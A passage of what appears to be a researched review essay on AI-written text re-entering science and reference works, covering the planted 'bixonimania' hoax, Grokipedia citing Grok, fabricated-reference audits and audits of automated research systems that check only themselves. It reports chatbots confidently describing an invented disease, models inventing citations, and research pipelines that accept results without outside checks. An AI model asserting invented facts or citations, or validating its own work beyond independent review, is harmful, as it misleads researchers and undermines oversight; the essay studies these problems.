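A reader who saw only part of a paper could still miss all this. The title of the second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), by "Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep", describes its method as an "r-BS design". But the abstract reads like a report of an ordinary trial in which 25 of 50 volunteers sat under blue light for twelve hours a day over four weeks. Its only giveaway is a technical detail, the light's stated wavelength of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red, not blue.

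A search system that reads only the best-matching passages, as PaperQA2 does, can miss the warnings for the same reason. A question about the causes of dark eyelids would match the description of the disease far better than the acknowledgements, so the model might never receive the passage about the Starship Enterprise.

### Search or training

According to Smithsonian magazine, which draws on the *Nature* report, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" in April 2024. Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers followed questions that named the disease, but others followed questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. The latter are more worrying because the users had not suggested the diagnosis.

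Osmanovic Thunström intended to show how training works, but the April answers almost certainly came from search. A search engine could have indexed a blog post written in March within days, but a model in public use in April could hardly have been trained on it.

The dates also give her less reason to be surprised at how much weight the systems gave to preprints. The second preprint did not exist in April, and the first had been online for at most five days by the end of the month. Any answer from earlier in April that drew on the planted texts must have drawn on the blog posts.

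For answers given in 2025 or later, training is also a realistic explanation, because new models could by then have learned the word from the preprints, the blog posts or the *Cureus* paper. To distinguish training from search, someone would have to ask a model the same questions with search on and off, and also ask them of models whose training data ended before and after March 2024. Several chatbots began to give corrected answers after the hoax became public. Search could explain this, since it would now return news reports about the hoax, but companies could also have corrected such a well-publicised mistake directly.

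The experiment had no control, such as a second invented disease that the team never wrote about. Chatbots sometimes answer as if a made-up term in a question were real, so without a control it is impossible to tell how many of the answers depended on the planted texts. Gemini's mention of blue light suggests that it had found them, unless the question already included that detail. The reported answers are also individual examples, so they don't show how often a chatbot got it wrong.

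### From a preprint to a journal

The *Cureus* paper is better evidence, because anyone can follow the reference. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with periorbital melanosis (POM), or dark circles around the eyes, at a hospital in northern India. Their discussion section describes bixonimania as "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cites the second preprint.

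The false sentence, about a disease caused by blue light, seemed to support Banchhor and colleagues' finding that patients with more severe dark circles spent more time in front of screens, from an average of 3.1 hours in mild cases to 6.6 in severe ones. The link with blue light was only a hypothesis in the preprint's abstract, but they stated it as a fact and added that research on the mechanism was under way. Nothing else in their study depended on the false sentence, and they diagnosed none of their patients with bixonimania.

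It is unknown how the reference got into the paper. The authors may have found the preprint through an ordinary search and read only the abstract, or a chatbot may have suggested it. The journal's notice, *Retraction* (2026), doesn't mention AI. The editor-in-chief wrote that the journal retracted the paper because three of its references were irrelevant, including one to a fictitious disease, and that the staff no longer had confidence in the "accuracy or provenance" of the work. The authors disagreed with the decision. The notice doesn't identify the other two references, but one may be a paper on the concept of stress, which Banchhor and colleagues cite for a sign of thyroid disease.

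The retraction came 16 months after publication. During that time, an AI writer that read only journal papers could have learned of bixonimania from a peer-reviewed source. Neither checking for retractions nor comparing the AI writer's sentence with its source would have revealed the mistake. The preprint stayed up for 23 months, until the server withdrew it three days after the *Nature* report.

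### An average effect and a traceable case

The Wikipedia trial estimates an average effect but can't identify any individual paper that changed because of it. The word "bixonimania", by contrast, had no other origin, so its appearance in *Cureus* must trace back to the planted texts. But this one case doesn't show how many authors came across the preprints and ignored them.

A search for the invented word could return only the team's own texts, while a false claim about a well-known gene would appear among hundreds of other papers. Banchhor and colleagues counted only about 100 indexed articles on dark circles, so a new preprint would be one of few results even in a search that didn't use the invented word. The result therefore applies better to little-studied genes than to famous ones.

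The two results also can't be combined to estimate how often false claims spread. Scientists who pick up vocabulary from a sound article might reject a false one, and Wikipedia's editors might delete it before anyone read it. The bixonimania case shows only that even an absurd claim can get past a journal paper's authors, reviewers and editors.

The operator of an AI writer could run an experiment with the strengths of both. The AI would write articles on many genes, and the operator would publish a random half. Each article would contain a distinctive but accurate phrase, so the experiment would not require misleading readers. The operator could then trace later papers containing one of the phrases to a particular article, and use the unpublished half to estimate how often such phrases appear by chance.

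FutureHouse had enough material for such a trial when it drafted articles on 15,616 genes. If those articles had varied as much as the chemistry ones, a trial of that size would have cut the standard error from 0.036 points to about 0.002. But if influence is proportional to readership, a page with 100 views a month would have an effect of only about 0.003 points. Even this trial could not reliably detect that from overall similarity, so detecting it would require the distinctive phrases.

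## What is observed in encyclopedias and papers

In the field experiments, researchers knew which texts they had planted. Elsewhere, few people record that a model wrote a text, so an observer has to infer this from traces such as a footnote, an odd phrase or a reference to a paper that does not exist. These traces can show that an encyclopedia or journal contains model-written text, but they seldom identify the model. It is even harder to tell whether the text later reached that model.

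### Grokipedia's citations of Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched its encyclopedia Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 articles. The company's language model, Grok, writes and revises the articles and chooses their sources, while readers can only suggest corrections. Grok also answers questions on Musk's social network X, where users can publish their conversations with it. The system that writes Grokipedia can then find and cite those answers like any other web page.

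Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, analysed 883,858 Grokipedia articles, which they downloaded within three days of the site's launch. They found 232 citations of @grok, Grok's own account on X, and 1,050 links to published conversations with Grok. English Wikipedia, which they used for comparison, did not cite @grok.

Triedman and Mantzarlis suggest that "LLM auto-citogenesis" may be occurring on Grokipedia. Citogenesis, a word from the web comic *xkcd*, happens when someone copies an unsupported claim and others then cite the copy as its source. In the version they describe, users prompt a model to write something on another site, and the same model or a closely related one uses that text as a source for an encyclopedia.

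Such citations were rare. Judging from the percentages the researchers give for other sources, Grokipedia had more than 40 million citations, of which about three in every 100,000 linked to Grok. Even if each was in a different article, they would have appeared in only one article in 690.

The Grokipedia article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium, contained one of them. An X user had asked Grok, "Can you dig up some dirt on Guy Verhofstadt please?" Grok's answer ended, "The dirt's there—some solid, some speculative." It claimed that the aftermath of a 1999 scandal over dioxin-contaminated food had affected public trust during Verhofstadt's time in office. The article's first section repeated this claim and cited the conversation as its source.

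The scandal was real, and the claim may be accurate. But the user had asked for unflattering material, and the article included some of it without mentioning the request or Grok's warning that part of the answer was speculative. A reader who follows the link can see the request and the warning.

The conversation, the sentence and the link between them are all documented, but how Grok came to cite the conversation is less clear. It may have found the claim there, or it may have written the sentence first and then searched for a page to support it. Either process would have left the same footnote. Different versions of Grok may also have written the two texts. Because the source was a chatbot's answer and not an earlier Grokipedia article, the case shows that a model family's text returned through retrieval, but not that the encyclopedia's own text did.

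### What the citation count misses

Grokipedia's references don't reliably show where its text came from. At launch, 56% of its articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia, yet the encyclopedia cited Wikipedia and its sister sites only 445 times. The article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India had no such notice, but its opening matched Wikipedia's word for word, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996". Grokipedia could have reused Grok's earlier answers in the same way without citing them, so the 1,282 links may cover only a small part of what it reused.

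They also describe only the first version, and Lawfare later found signs of a mass rewrite. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) compared 1,000 much-edited Wikipedia articles with their Grokipedia counterparts in September 2026. Grokipedia relied proportionally more on user-generated content and on reports by campaign groups and think tanks, and less on academic and journalistic sources. The study sorted nearly 600,000 citations into eight categories, but none is for text written by a language model, so it can't show whether Grokipedia still cites Grok as often as it did at launch.

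The training route is even harder to observe, because xAI has not disclosed what it trains Grok on. If Grokipedia articles are in the data, nobody outside the company can tell how many there are or whether they affect the model.

Grokipedia may also be changing Wikipedia, the human-written encyclopedia from which it took much of its text. Mehdizadeh and colleagues describe a study by Leung and Strumpf, who treated Grokipedia's launch as a natural experiment on 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies. After the launch, pages with a Grokipedia counterpart received more views and more human edits, and editing increased more where the two versions differed more. Editors may have been correcting Wikipedia, defending it or borrowing from Grokipedia. These would affect a model later trained on the edited pages very differently, but the number of edits doesn't distinguish between them.

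### How often other chatbots cite Grokipedia

Other companies' chatbots soon began to cite Grokipedia too. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn't the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk's Grokipedia* quotes a report by The Verge with figures from Ahrefs, a search-traffic data company. In a sample of 13.6 million prompts, Ahrefs found that more than 263,000 ChatGPT responses, or about 1.9%, cited Grokipedia. These responses cited around 95,000 different Grokipedia pages. ChatGPT cited English Wikipedia about 2.9 million times in the same sample.

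The marketing firm Profound estimated that Grokipedia received far less, 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations, according to Storyboard18. Part of the difference is that Ahrefs counted responses while Profound counted citations, and one response can contain many citations. But even if every response had ten, Ahrefs' figure would correspond to about 0.2% of citations, at least ten times Profound's estimate. The remaining gap probably reflects which questions each firm put to ChatGPT, so neither figure reliably shows what ordinary users see.

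In a smaller test by the Guardian, GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia nine times in answers to more than a dozen questions, Dataconomy reports. It cited Grokipedia on more obscure subjects, but not on those where the press had widely reported the site's mistakes, such as the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. In one case it repeated claims about the historian Sir Richard Evans that the Guardian had already debunked. The sample is small and journalists chose the questions, but the result fits the expectation that an AI-written page has the most influence where there are few others to cite.

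*Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026) gives newer Ahrefs figures that cover several AI systems. By March 2026, Ahrefs had counted 356,200 citations of Grokipedia and 24.9 million of Wikipedia, about 70 times as many. Wikipedia received an estimated 1,615 times as many visits from search engines, so relative to those visits, AI systems cited Grokipedia about 23 times as often as Wikipedia. Counting only Grokipedia's human readers would therefore greatly understate how widely its text could spread.

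By then, however, Grokipedia was already losing its place in search results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Seeing Decline In Google Search Visibility* (2026) reported in February that the site's Google rankings had surged into January and then dropped quickly. A later report from the same site, *Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility* (2026), described a similar fall in Google's AI answers and in ChatGPT, and an August update found that the drops were continuing. Stan Ventures' *The Rise and Fall of Grokipedia* reports that daily mentions in Google's AI Overviews fell from 1,000 on 10 January to 132 on 1 April, and that ChatGPT's mentions had stopped by the end of February. These figures may be unreliable, because the same article dates some of the mentions to more than three weeks before Grokipedia's launch.

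Peec AI, another company that sells data on AI search, says citations fell because rankings fell, since chatbots find many of their sources through search engines. It says Grok also uses Google Search. If so, a change in Google's ranking could have made Grok less likely to find Grokipedia, even if xAI had done nothing. The simultaneous falls support this explanation but don't prove it, because chatbot companies could also have decided to exclude the site. None of the firms published a test that separated these causes.

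### Machine-translated Wikipedias

If a language has little other text online, a small encyclopedia in that language can be a larger part of what a model learns than its readership suggests. Jacob Judah reported on several such Wikipedias for MIT Technology Review in September 2025. When Kenneth Wehr took charge of the Greenlandic edition, it had about 1,500 articles, and people who did not speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of them. Contributors had increasingly used machine translation without correcting the results, and one article gave the population of Canada as 41. Wehr deleted most of the articles and eventually asked for the edition to be closed. Wikipedia's language committee agreed. Volunteers on four editions in African languages estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations.

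Judah worries that these pages then become training data. A translation system produces faulty Greenlandic, a contributor posts it on Wikipedia, and a developer collects it to train another system. That system learns the errors as correct usage, and contributors use it to write more pages.

The faulty pages are documented, although the percentages are volunteers' judgements, not counts from a log of how people wrote the articles. Developers are also known to train on Wikipedia, which made up 3% of the weighted training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, according to Mehdizadeh and colleagues. The last step is an inference. To test it, a developer would have to train one translation system with the suspect pages and another without them, then ask fluent speakers to compare the results. No such comparison appears to exist for Greenlandic.

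The possibility is still worth taking seriously because pages from one translation system are likely to share its mistakes, and in the equations for recursive training, errors in a common direction did not average out as the data grew. Greenlandic, with fewer than 60,000 speakers, has far less other text than English to dilute such errors. Closing the edition prevents new faulty pages from appearing there, but it does not remove old ones from datasets that developers have already collected.

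### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has appeared in about two dozen papers, although no such technique exists. Aaron Snoswell, Kevin Witzenberger and Rayane El Masri traced its history in an article for The Conversation in April 2025.

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" appears in digitised copies of two papers from the 1950s, because the software that converted the scans to text joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the other. The phrase turned up in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably through a translation error, since the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers that contained it.

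The researchers also asked language models to continue passages from the original papers. GPT-3 produced the nonsense phrase, but the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The phrase persisted in later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The most likely source was Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages that many developers use for training.

This is good evidence that models absorbed the phrase from text, but it does not establish whether they learned it from the 1950s scans, the Iranian papers or both. The evidence that the phrase then passed from models into new papers is weaker still. Some authors may have accepted it from a chatbot, but others could have made the same translation error or copied an earlier paper. The test also used passages close to the original wording, so it shows what the models had memorised, not how often they would suggest the phrase to someone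 describing an experiment. Showing that a paper got the phrase from a model would require an author's chat history or drafts.

Like "bixonimania", the invented eye disease, the phrase can be traced only because it is so odd. If the software had joined two columns into a plausible sentence, nobody would have thought to look for it.

### References to papers that do not exist

Invented references are easier to find systematically, because a cited paper either exists or does not. In a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026, Maxim Topaz and colleagues reported an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers in the open-access part of PubMed Central, an online library of full-text articles. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. The team took references with an identifier, a code that should lead to the cited paper, and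 checked whether the code led to a paper with the title given in the reference. If it did not, software searched for the title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of them.

The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one. The share had risen to one in 458 by 2025, and papers from early 2026 (up to mid-February) reached one in 277, a tenfold increase in just over two years. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes the rise as twelvefold, which fits the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rather than the share of papers affected.

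Most affected papers contained one or two fabricated references, but a 2025 paper on surgical techniques for rerouting urine had 18 among the 30 that were checked. Their titles fitted the paper's narrow subject, and their listed authors were real urologists. The system's precision was 91%, so about one in eleven of the references it flagged was not fabricated. If those errors were spread evenly, the latest figure would be closer to one paper in 300, and the trend would be the same.

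The estimate of 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 comes from the second large audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central and the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. The researchers searched for each cited title in an index built from two scholarly databases and matched 95.1% of references. They used a language model to help remove non-academic entries and repair badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. They found some of those through Google Scholar.

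Real references sometimes fail such a check because of misprints or gaps in the databases. That failure rate was fairly stable until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues used it as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. The annual total of 146,932 assumes that the trends up to August continued until December. It is an estimate for a whole literature and doesn't identify which references are false.

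In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) compare the two studies and point out that neither proves that a language model produced any given citation.

| | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2023 to February 2026 | January 2020 to August 2025 |
| References checked | 97.1 million, all with an identifier | 111 million, with or without one |
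| What they counted | Individual titles found in no database | Rise in unmatched titles above the level before 2023 |
| Main result | 4,046 fabricated references | An estimated 146,932 in 2025 |

The results differ by far more than they appear to in the table. Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained 8,140 hallucinated references in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz's team found in the archive's open-access part for a period of more than three years.

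The rule about identifiers probably explains much of the difference. An invented paper often has no working identifier, and Topaz's audit left out about 28 million references that lacked one. Practical Neurology notes that Topaz's team estimated how many flagged references were really fabricated, but not how many fabricated ones it missed. Zhao's method includes references without identifiers, but it would overestimate the problem if authors have started citing more real work that the databases don't cover. Manually checking a random sample of references without identifiers would help explain the difference. Until then, the smaller number is best read as a minimum and the larger one as an estimate that depends on the baseline.

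Smaller audits with manual checks also found a rise in hallucinated references. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all the papers from three major language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 had at least one hallucinated reference, and half of those were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent meeting. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that confirmed cases in the proceedings of the main US computing education conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

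That study began with 464 suspicious references across its collection and confirmed only 30. Badalova and Mayr tested five detection tools on 104 references, of which 33 were false or had serious errors. The most sensitive tool, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references.

### What caused the rise

The timing and the pattern across fields both suggest that hallucinated references come from language models. Zhao and colleagues estimated how much each arXiv subfield used language models for writing and found a correlation of 0.44 with its rate of hallucinated references. The association is clear but leaves about four-fifths of the variation between subfields unexplained.

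Topaz's team also lists paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) and changes in how journals are indexed as possible causes. In one surgical journal, the same two authors were at the centre of 11 papers with 15 fabricated references on subjects as different as gene editing and gut bacteria. Paper mills can use language models too, so the explanations overlap.

The steepest rise came in mid-2024, well after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the audits differ on why. Topaz and colleagues point to the 100 to 200 days that journals take to publish a submission. But Zhao and colleagues found the same turning point on preprint servers, where papers appear almost at once. They suggest that the change came with newer AI tools that search the web and assemble citations automatically. This explanation fits the preprint data better, though the study doesn't record which tools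 the authors used.

False references may be a small part of what models contribute to reference lists. In earlier experiments, between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references that models suggested did not exist. At the lowest rate, each false reference would come with about four real ones if authors kept every suggestion, and with more if they removed some of the false ones. An audit cannot identify the real references that models suggested, even if the cited paper does not support the sentence, as with the mouse study cited for the promise of QRN1 as a drug target.

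### How an invented reference gains a record

Most invented references survive the checks that might remove them. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected.

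Citation databases can make an invented paper look real. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found that a growing share of unmatched references already had such an entry, and that this share has risen steeply since 2024. A researcher who looks up the title finds a record in a respected database, but the record exists only because someone else cited the same invented paper.

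The audit is also vulnerable to this problem. It accepts a title as valid if Google Scholar shows consistent evidence that several papers have cited it. This is reasonable for old or obscure works that no database holds, but an invented reference could also pass once enough authors had copied it. The audit may therefore miss the most widely copied invented references.

Topaz said in a statement quoted by HealthDay that other papers were already citing some of the fabricated references. This is ordinary citogenesis, in which people or their software copy references from one paper to the next. Zhao and colleagues add that language models often train on the same open-access papers, so new models could learn the fabricated references. They present this as a risk and did not test any model for it.

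An AI writer like WikiCrow could not use the invented reference directly, because there is no full text for PaperQA2 to read. But the system can still read the real paper that contains the false reference, repeat the sentence it was meant to support, and cite that paper accurately. Readers then see the claim with a real source and no sign of the false reference, as in the QRN1 example.

### More papers, and prose that says less about quality

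Language models also affect how much researchers write. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints up to June 2024. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then used the differences in word choice to identify later abstracts that a model had probably helped to write. They counted an author as an adopter from the first such abstract. Adopters then posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN than similar authors who had not adopted the technology.

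The researchers caution that they do not identify a cause. An author counts as an adopter only after posting a paper that the detector flags, which is more likely when the author is posting many papers. Part of the apparent effect may therefore come from busy periods that would have happened anyway. The detector also covers only abstracts, misses text that authors have heavily edited, and cannot identify which co-author used a model.

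Their finding on quality is more relevant to selection among texts. Papers with more complex writing, meaning longer sentences and words, were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 if they showed no signs of a language model, but less likely if they did. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Publication so soon is a crude measure of merit, but the reviewers' scores do not depend on how long a journal takes.

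*Large language models reshape the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 21.36 million abstracts from 2020 to 2024 and found that they shifted sharply towards more complex vocabulary and simpler sentence structure in the final year. The shift was larger among authors working in non-native English contexts, which is consistent with their using models to write in English. Elaborate prose used to be weak evidence that authors had taken care over a paper. If editors or search systems still reward it, they now partly select for the use of a language model. Future models will presumably train on many of these abstracts, but the study doesn't show how much that will strengthen the style.

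### A wider or narrower literature

In the simulations of citation choice, language models concentrated their citations on the same papers. Kusumegi and colleagues found no such effect among real authors. Authors who had adopted language models were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were on average about four and a half months newer and had 2.34% less citation impact. Readers showed a similar change after Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023. Compared with visitors from Google, those who came to arXiv from Bing opened more books, newer papers and papers with fewer citations.

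Zhao and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, found the opposite tendency. Real scientists named in hallucinated references had on average 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references. The valid references in the same papers also favoured prominent authors.

The two results can both be true. One covers everyone who appeared to write with a language model up to mid-2024, and measures how often others had cited the works. The other covers people who left at least one false reference in a paper, mostly after that date, and measures the fame of the authors. People who check least may accept more of the model's own choices, while more careful authors may use it to find candidates and then select from them. If so, the simulated preferences would apply best to an AI writer whose references nobody reviews. This is a guess, because neither study observed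 how the authors used their tools.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), later accepted by *Nature*, is often relevant to this debate, but it measures the use of AI as a research method rather than AI-written text. Hao and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 and identified 310,957 that used AI in this way. Most of that period predates chatbots, and the common methods included data classification and image recognition. Hao and colleagues describe their results for the era of language models as preliminary.

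They converted each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space in which papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measured the diameter of random batches. Batches of AI-assisted papers had a diameter 4.63% smaller than batches of other papers. The researchers also report 22% less engagement among scientists, and conclude that AI tends to automate established fields instead of opening new ones. However, individual scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who didn't.

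According to the abstract, AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied". But the 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers, not a fall over time, and AI-assisted papers made up only 0.75% of the total. A narrow group of papers can join a literature without narrowing the rest, unless it draws people or money away from other subjects.

Hao and colleagues found that data availability was a major factor in where scientists used AI, while funding priority and a topic's earlier impact had almost no relation to it. An AI writer could have a different effect, because it needs papers to summarise rather than large datasets to analyse. Separate measurements would be needed to determine whether articles like WikiCrow's lead researchers to neglected genes or only describe those genes more confidently than the evidence allows.

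## Audits of automated research systems, and ways to break the loop

Examining a system's design is easier than tracing its text through a literature, and the design can show whether anyone outside has to check a result before the system builds on it. In *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) audited 21 systems in which language models propose ideas, test them and evaluate the results. They use "workflow closure" to mean completing this cycle without human help. "Scientific closure" also requires that people, tests and goals outside the system can overturn its results.

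The audit leaves out systems that only search and summarise the literature, so WikiCrow would not qualify. But some of the audited systems write papers, which an AI writer may read as evidence.

### What the audit found

Wang and colleagues looked for three kinds of failure, which they call collapses:

- In objective collapse, a single score decides which results the system keeps, although research usually has several aims that can conflict, such as accuracy, robustness and cost.
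- In validation collapse, the only checks come from the system itself, from closely related models or from a benchmark the system is already trying to beat.
- In acceptance collapse, the work ends with a score or a finished-looking paper, and other researchers have no regular way to dispute or reuse the result.

The researchers marked a collapse as strong if internal signals alone controlled that part of the system. They marked it as weak if the developers had added something broader, such as a reviewer from another model family, but acceptance still did not depend on an independent check. They marked it as mitigated if a result had to pass an outside check before the system accepted it.

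| Collapse | Strong | Weak | Mitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| Validation | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| Acceptance | 19 | 2 | 0 |

The AI Scientist, from Sakana AI, generates ideas, runs experiments as code, writes a paper and scores it with an automated reviewer. Wang and colleagues rated its objective collapse as strong and the other two kinds as weak, because its developers had submitted generated papers to human reviewers at a conference workshop. Those reviews came after the system had finished, so they could not change what it accepted. AI Scientist-v2, which extends the same pipeline, received strong ratings for all three. The first version's two weak ratings therefore depend on which version gets credit for the workshop papers, not on a difference in how the two run.

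The zeros in the last column partly reflect how the researchers chose the systems. They set aside four others, as contrast cases, that had at least one mitigated rating. One writes mathematical proofs under a mathematician's supervision, and the proofs must pass Lean 4, a program that checks every logical step. Latent-Y designs antibodies and tests them in a laboratory. CRISPR-GPT plans gene-editing experiments and needs an expert's approval at critical points. The fourth, Robin, searches the literature for possible drugs and accepts a candidate only after laboratory tests. Its developers include Rodriques and White, who also worked on WikiCrow.

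The boundary between internal and external checks is not always clear. AIDE, which writes code to raise a score such as a place on a public leaderboard, received three strong ratings. But Wang and colleagues treat ERA, which also keeps code that scores well on public leaderboards, as an example of external evaluation. They don't report whether a second group of raters would assign the same labels.

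The audit also didn't test whether systems with strong ratings make more mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and others that comes closer. Coding agents wrote 117 computer science papers. When automated reviewers saw only the manuscripts, the best system's papers scored about as well as an average submission to a leading conference. When the reviewers could also inspect the files behind the papers, scores fell sharply, and none of the 117 met the standard of a top conference. An AI writer normally reads only the manuscript, so it wouldn't see the evidence that lowered the scores.

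### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Adding more AI reviewers doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) argues that science catches mistakes because the people who check a result usually differ in equipment, training and incentives from those who produced it. If agents built on the same language model handle every stage, an early mistake may never be checked independently. When one such agent replicates another's work, the replication is "an echo". If developers then train the next model on the flawed result, that result also influences which hypotheses the model proposes.

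Suppose each reviewer misses a given mistake 20% of the time. Three independent reviewers would all miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, they would all miss it about 10% of the time, and adding a hundred reviewers with the same blind spot would hardly help.

Jeannot's essay contains no measurements, and he may overstate how independent human scientists are, since researchers in one field often learn the same methods from the same textbooks. Language models agree strongly about which papers to cite, which suggests they share some judgements but doesn't show how often they make the same mistakes. ARIS, one of the audited systems, uses reviewers from several model families. Wang and colleagues still rated its validation collapse as weak instead of mitigated, because different models may have learned from overlapping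 data.

### The null result gap

Reviewers can also share a mistake because the literature they all read is biased. Scientists publish positive results more readily than null results, in which an experiment finds no effect. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, measures the resulting distortion as the "null result gap":

Δ = (share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful) − (share that are true or replicate)

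In psychology, a large project repeated 100 studies and replicated about 36% of the results. Chauhan assumes that the literature presents about 92% of its hypotheses as successful, which gives a gap of 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. The rough estimates of this gap for drug discovery and cancer biology are 0.60 and 0.35. The psychology gap may be smaller than 0.56, because true effects can fail to replicate and 36% may therefore understate the share of hypotheses that are true.

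Chauhan then argues that an AI system can make this bias worse at three stages. Search finds supporting papers more easily than null results, the model turns mixed evidence into a confident account, and an automated reviewer rewards confident claims. The "amplification index" multiplies one factor for each stage:

1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18

Chauhan chose these factors rather than measuring them in any system. The factor of 1.4 for search is based partly on a study in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results. But the null result gap already includes that bias, so including it in the search factor risks counting it twice. The factor of 1.3 for writing is based on evidence that language models overgeneralised scientific claims in 26% to 73% of summaries. The factor of 1.2 for review is based partly on automated judges' tendency to prefer the first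 answer presented, which has no obvious connection to positive findings.

Chauhan also tries lower factors and still finds amplification of 1.52 and 1.33. This is a weak test, because no factor can be below 1 by definition. A system that searches for contradictions, as PaperQA2 did in one experiment, might reduce the bias at that stage.

The index is not a prediction that the gap will double. Chauhan multiplies 0.56 by 2.18 to get 1.22 and notes that the result is not a probability. If 36% of hypotheses are true, the gap can't exceed 0.64, even when a system presents every hypothesis as successful. If the factor of 2.18 applied instead to the odds of a positive presentation, the share of positive presentations would rise from 92% to 96%, and the gap from 0.56 to 0.60.

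The argument is stronger without the numbers, because a system can't retrieve null results that nobody has indexed. Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it. Early studies supported the idea, but a large replication in 2016 found little evidence for it. A system that found only the early papers could propose new treatments based on ego depletion, with real references and no invented facts.

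### How one study becomes several

Chauhan describes two ways repetition can look like confirmation. In "ghost evidence accumulation", several AI systems read the same biased literature and reach the same false conclusion, and later systems count their papers as independent sources. In "replication laundering", one AI system cites another's claim as evidence, and the claim then reappears as a confirmation.

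Suppose the mouse study on QRN1 triples the odds that losing the gene slows scarring. A reader who started at even odds should then be 75% confident. Now suppose three AI systems each write a review repeating the result in different words. If the next AI writer also starts at even odds but treats the study and the three reviews as four independent findings, its odds become 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81 to 1. Its confidence rises to almost 99%, although only one group has studied any mice.

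Each review could be accurate on its own, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the problem. Chauhan concedes that the case for replication laundering is based on how these systems work, not on a documented example.

### Labels, exclusion and frozen corpora

Provenance labels are the easiest remedy. A record of how a text was produced would let search services and developers exclude the text or give it less weight, which would weaken both the retrieval and training routes. CycleResearcher, one of the audited systems, watermarks its papers, and its rules prohibit submitting them to real peer review. Jeannot discloses in his acknowledgement that he used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to help structure, draft and refine his essay.

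Such labels are easy to lose. PaperQA2 could use a paragraph of the essay without seeing the acknowledgement, and a researcher who copies a sentence will probably not copy its label. Wang and colleagues propose recording, for each claim, who checked it, how independent the checker was, what evidence the checker saw and whether the check changed anything. This would be more useful than an authorship label, but it takes more work, and they have not tested it.

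An operator can also exclude the AI writer's own texts from its searches. This blocks direct retrieval and needs no detector, since the operator has a copy of everything the system wrote. The accident with the leaked test questions, which left PaperQA2's results unchanged, supports the principle. Chauhan recommends that developers publish a "corpus card" describing what their system reads. Under the sample card, generated reports stay out of retrieval until a person has audited them. Some developers instead give AI agents access to each other's papers. Agent Laboratory, another audited system, comes with AgentRxiv, a shared archive for this purpose.

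The AI writer can easily exclude its own texts, but this filter won't catch the QRN1 sentence once a researcher repeats it in a paper. It would also miss the same mistake in an article by another company that uses the same language model.

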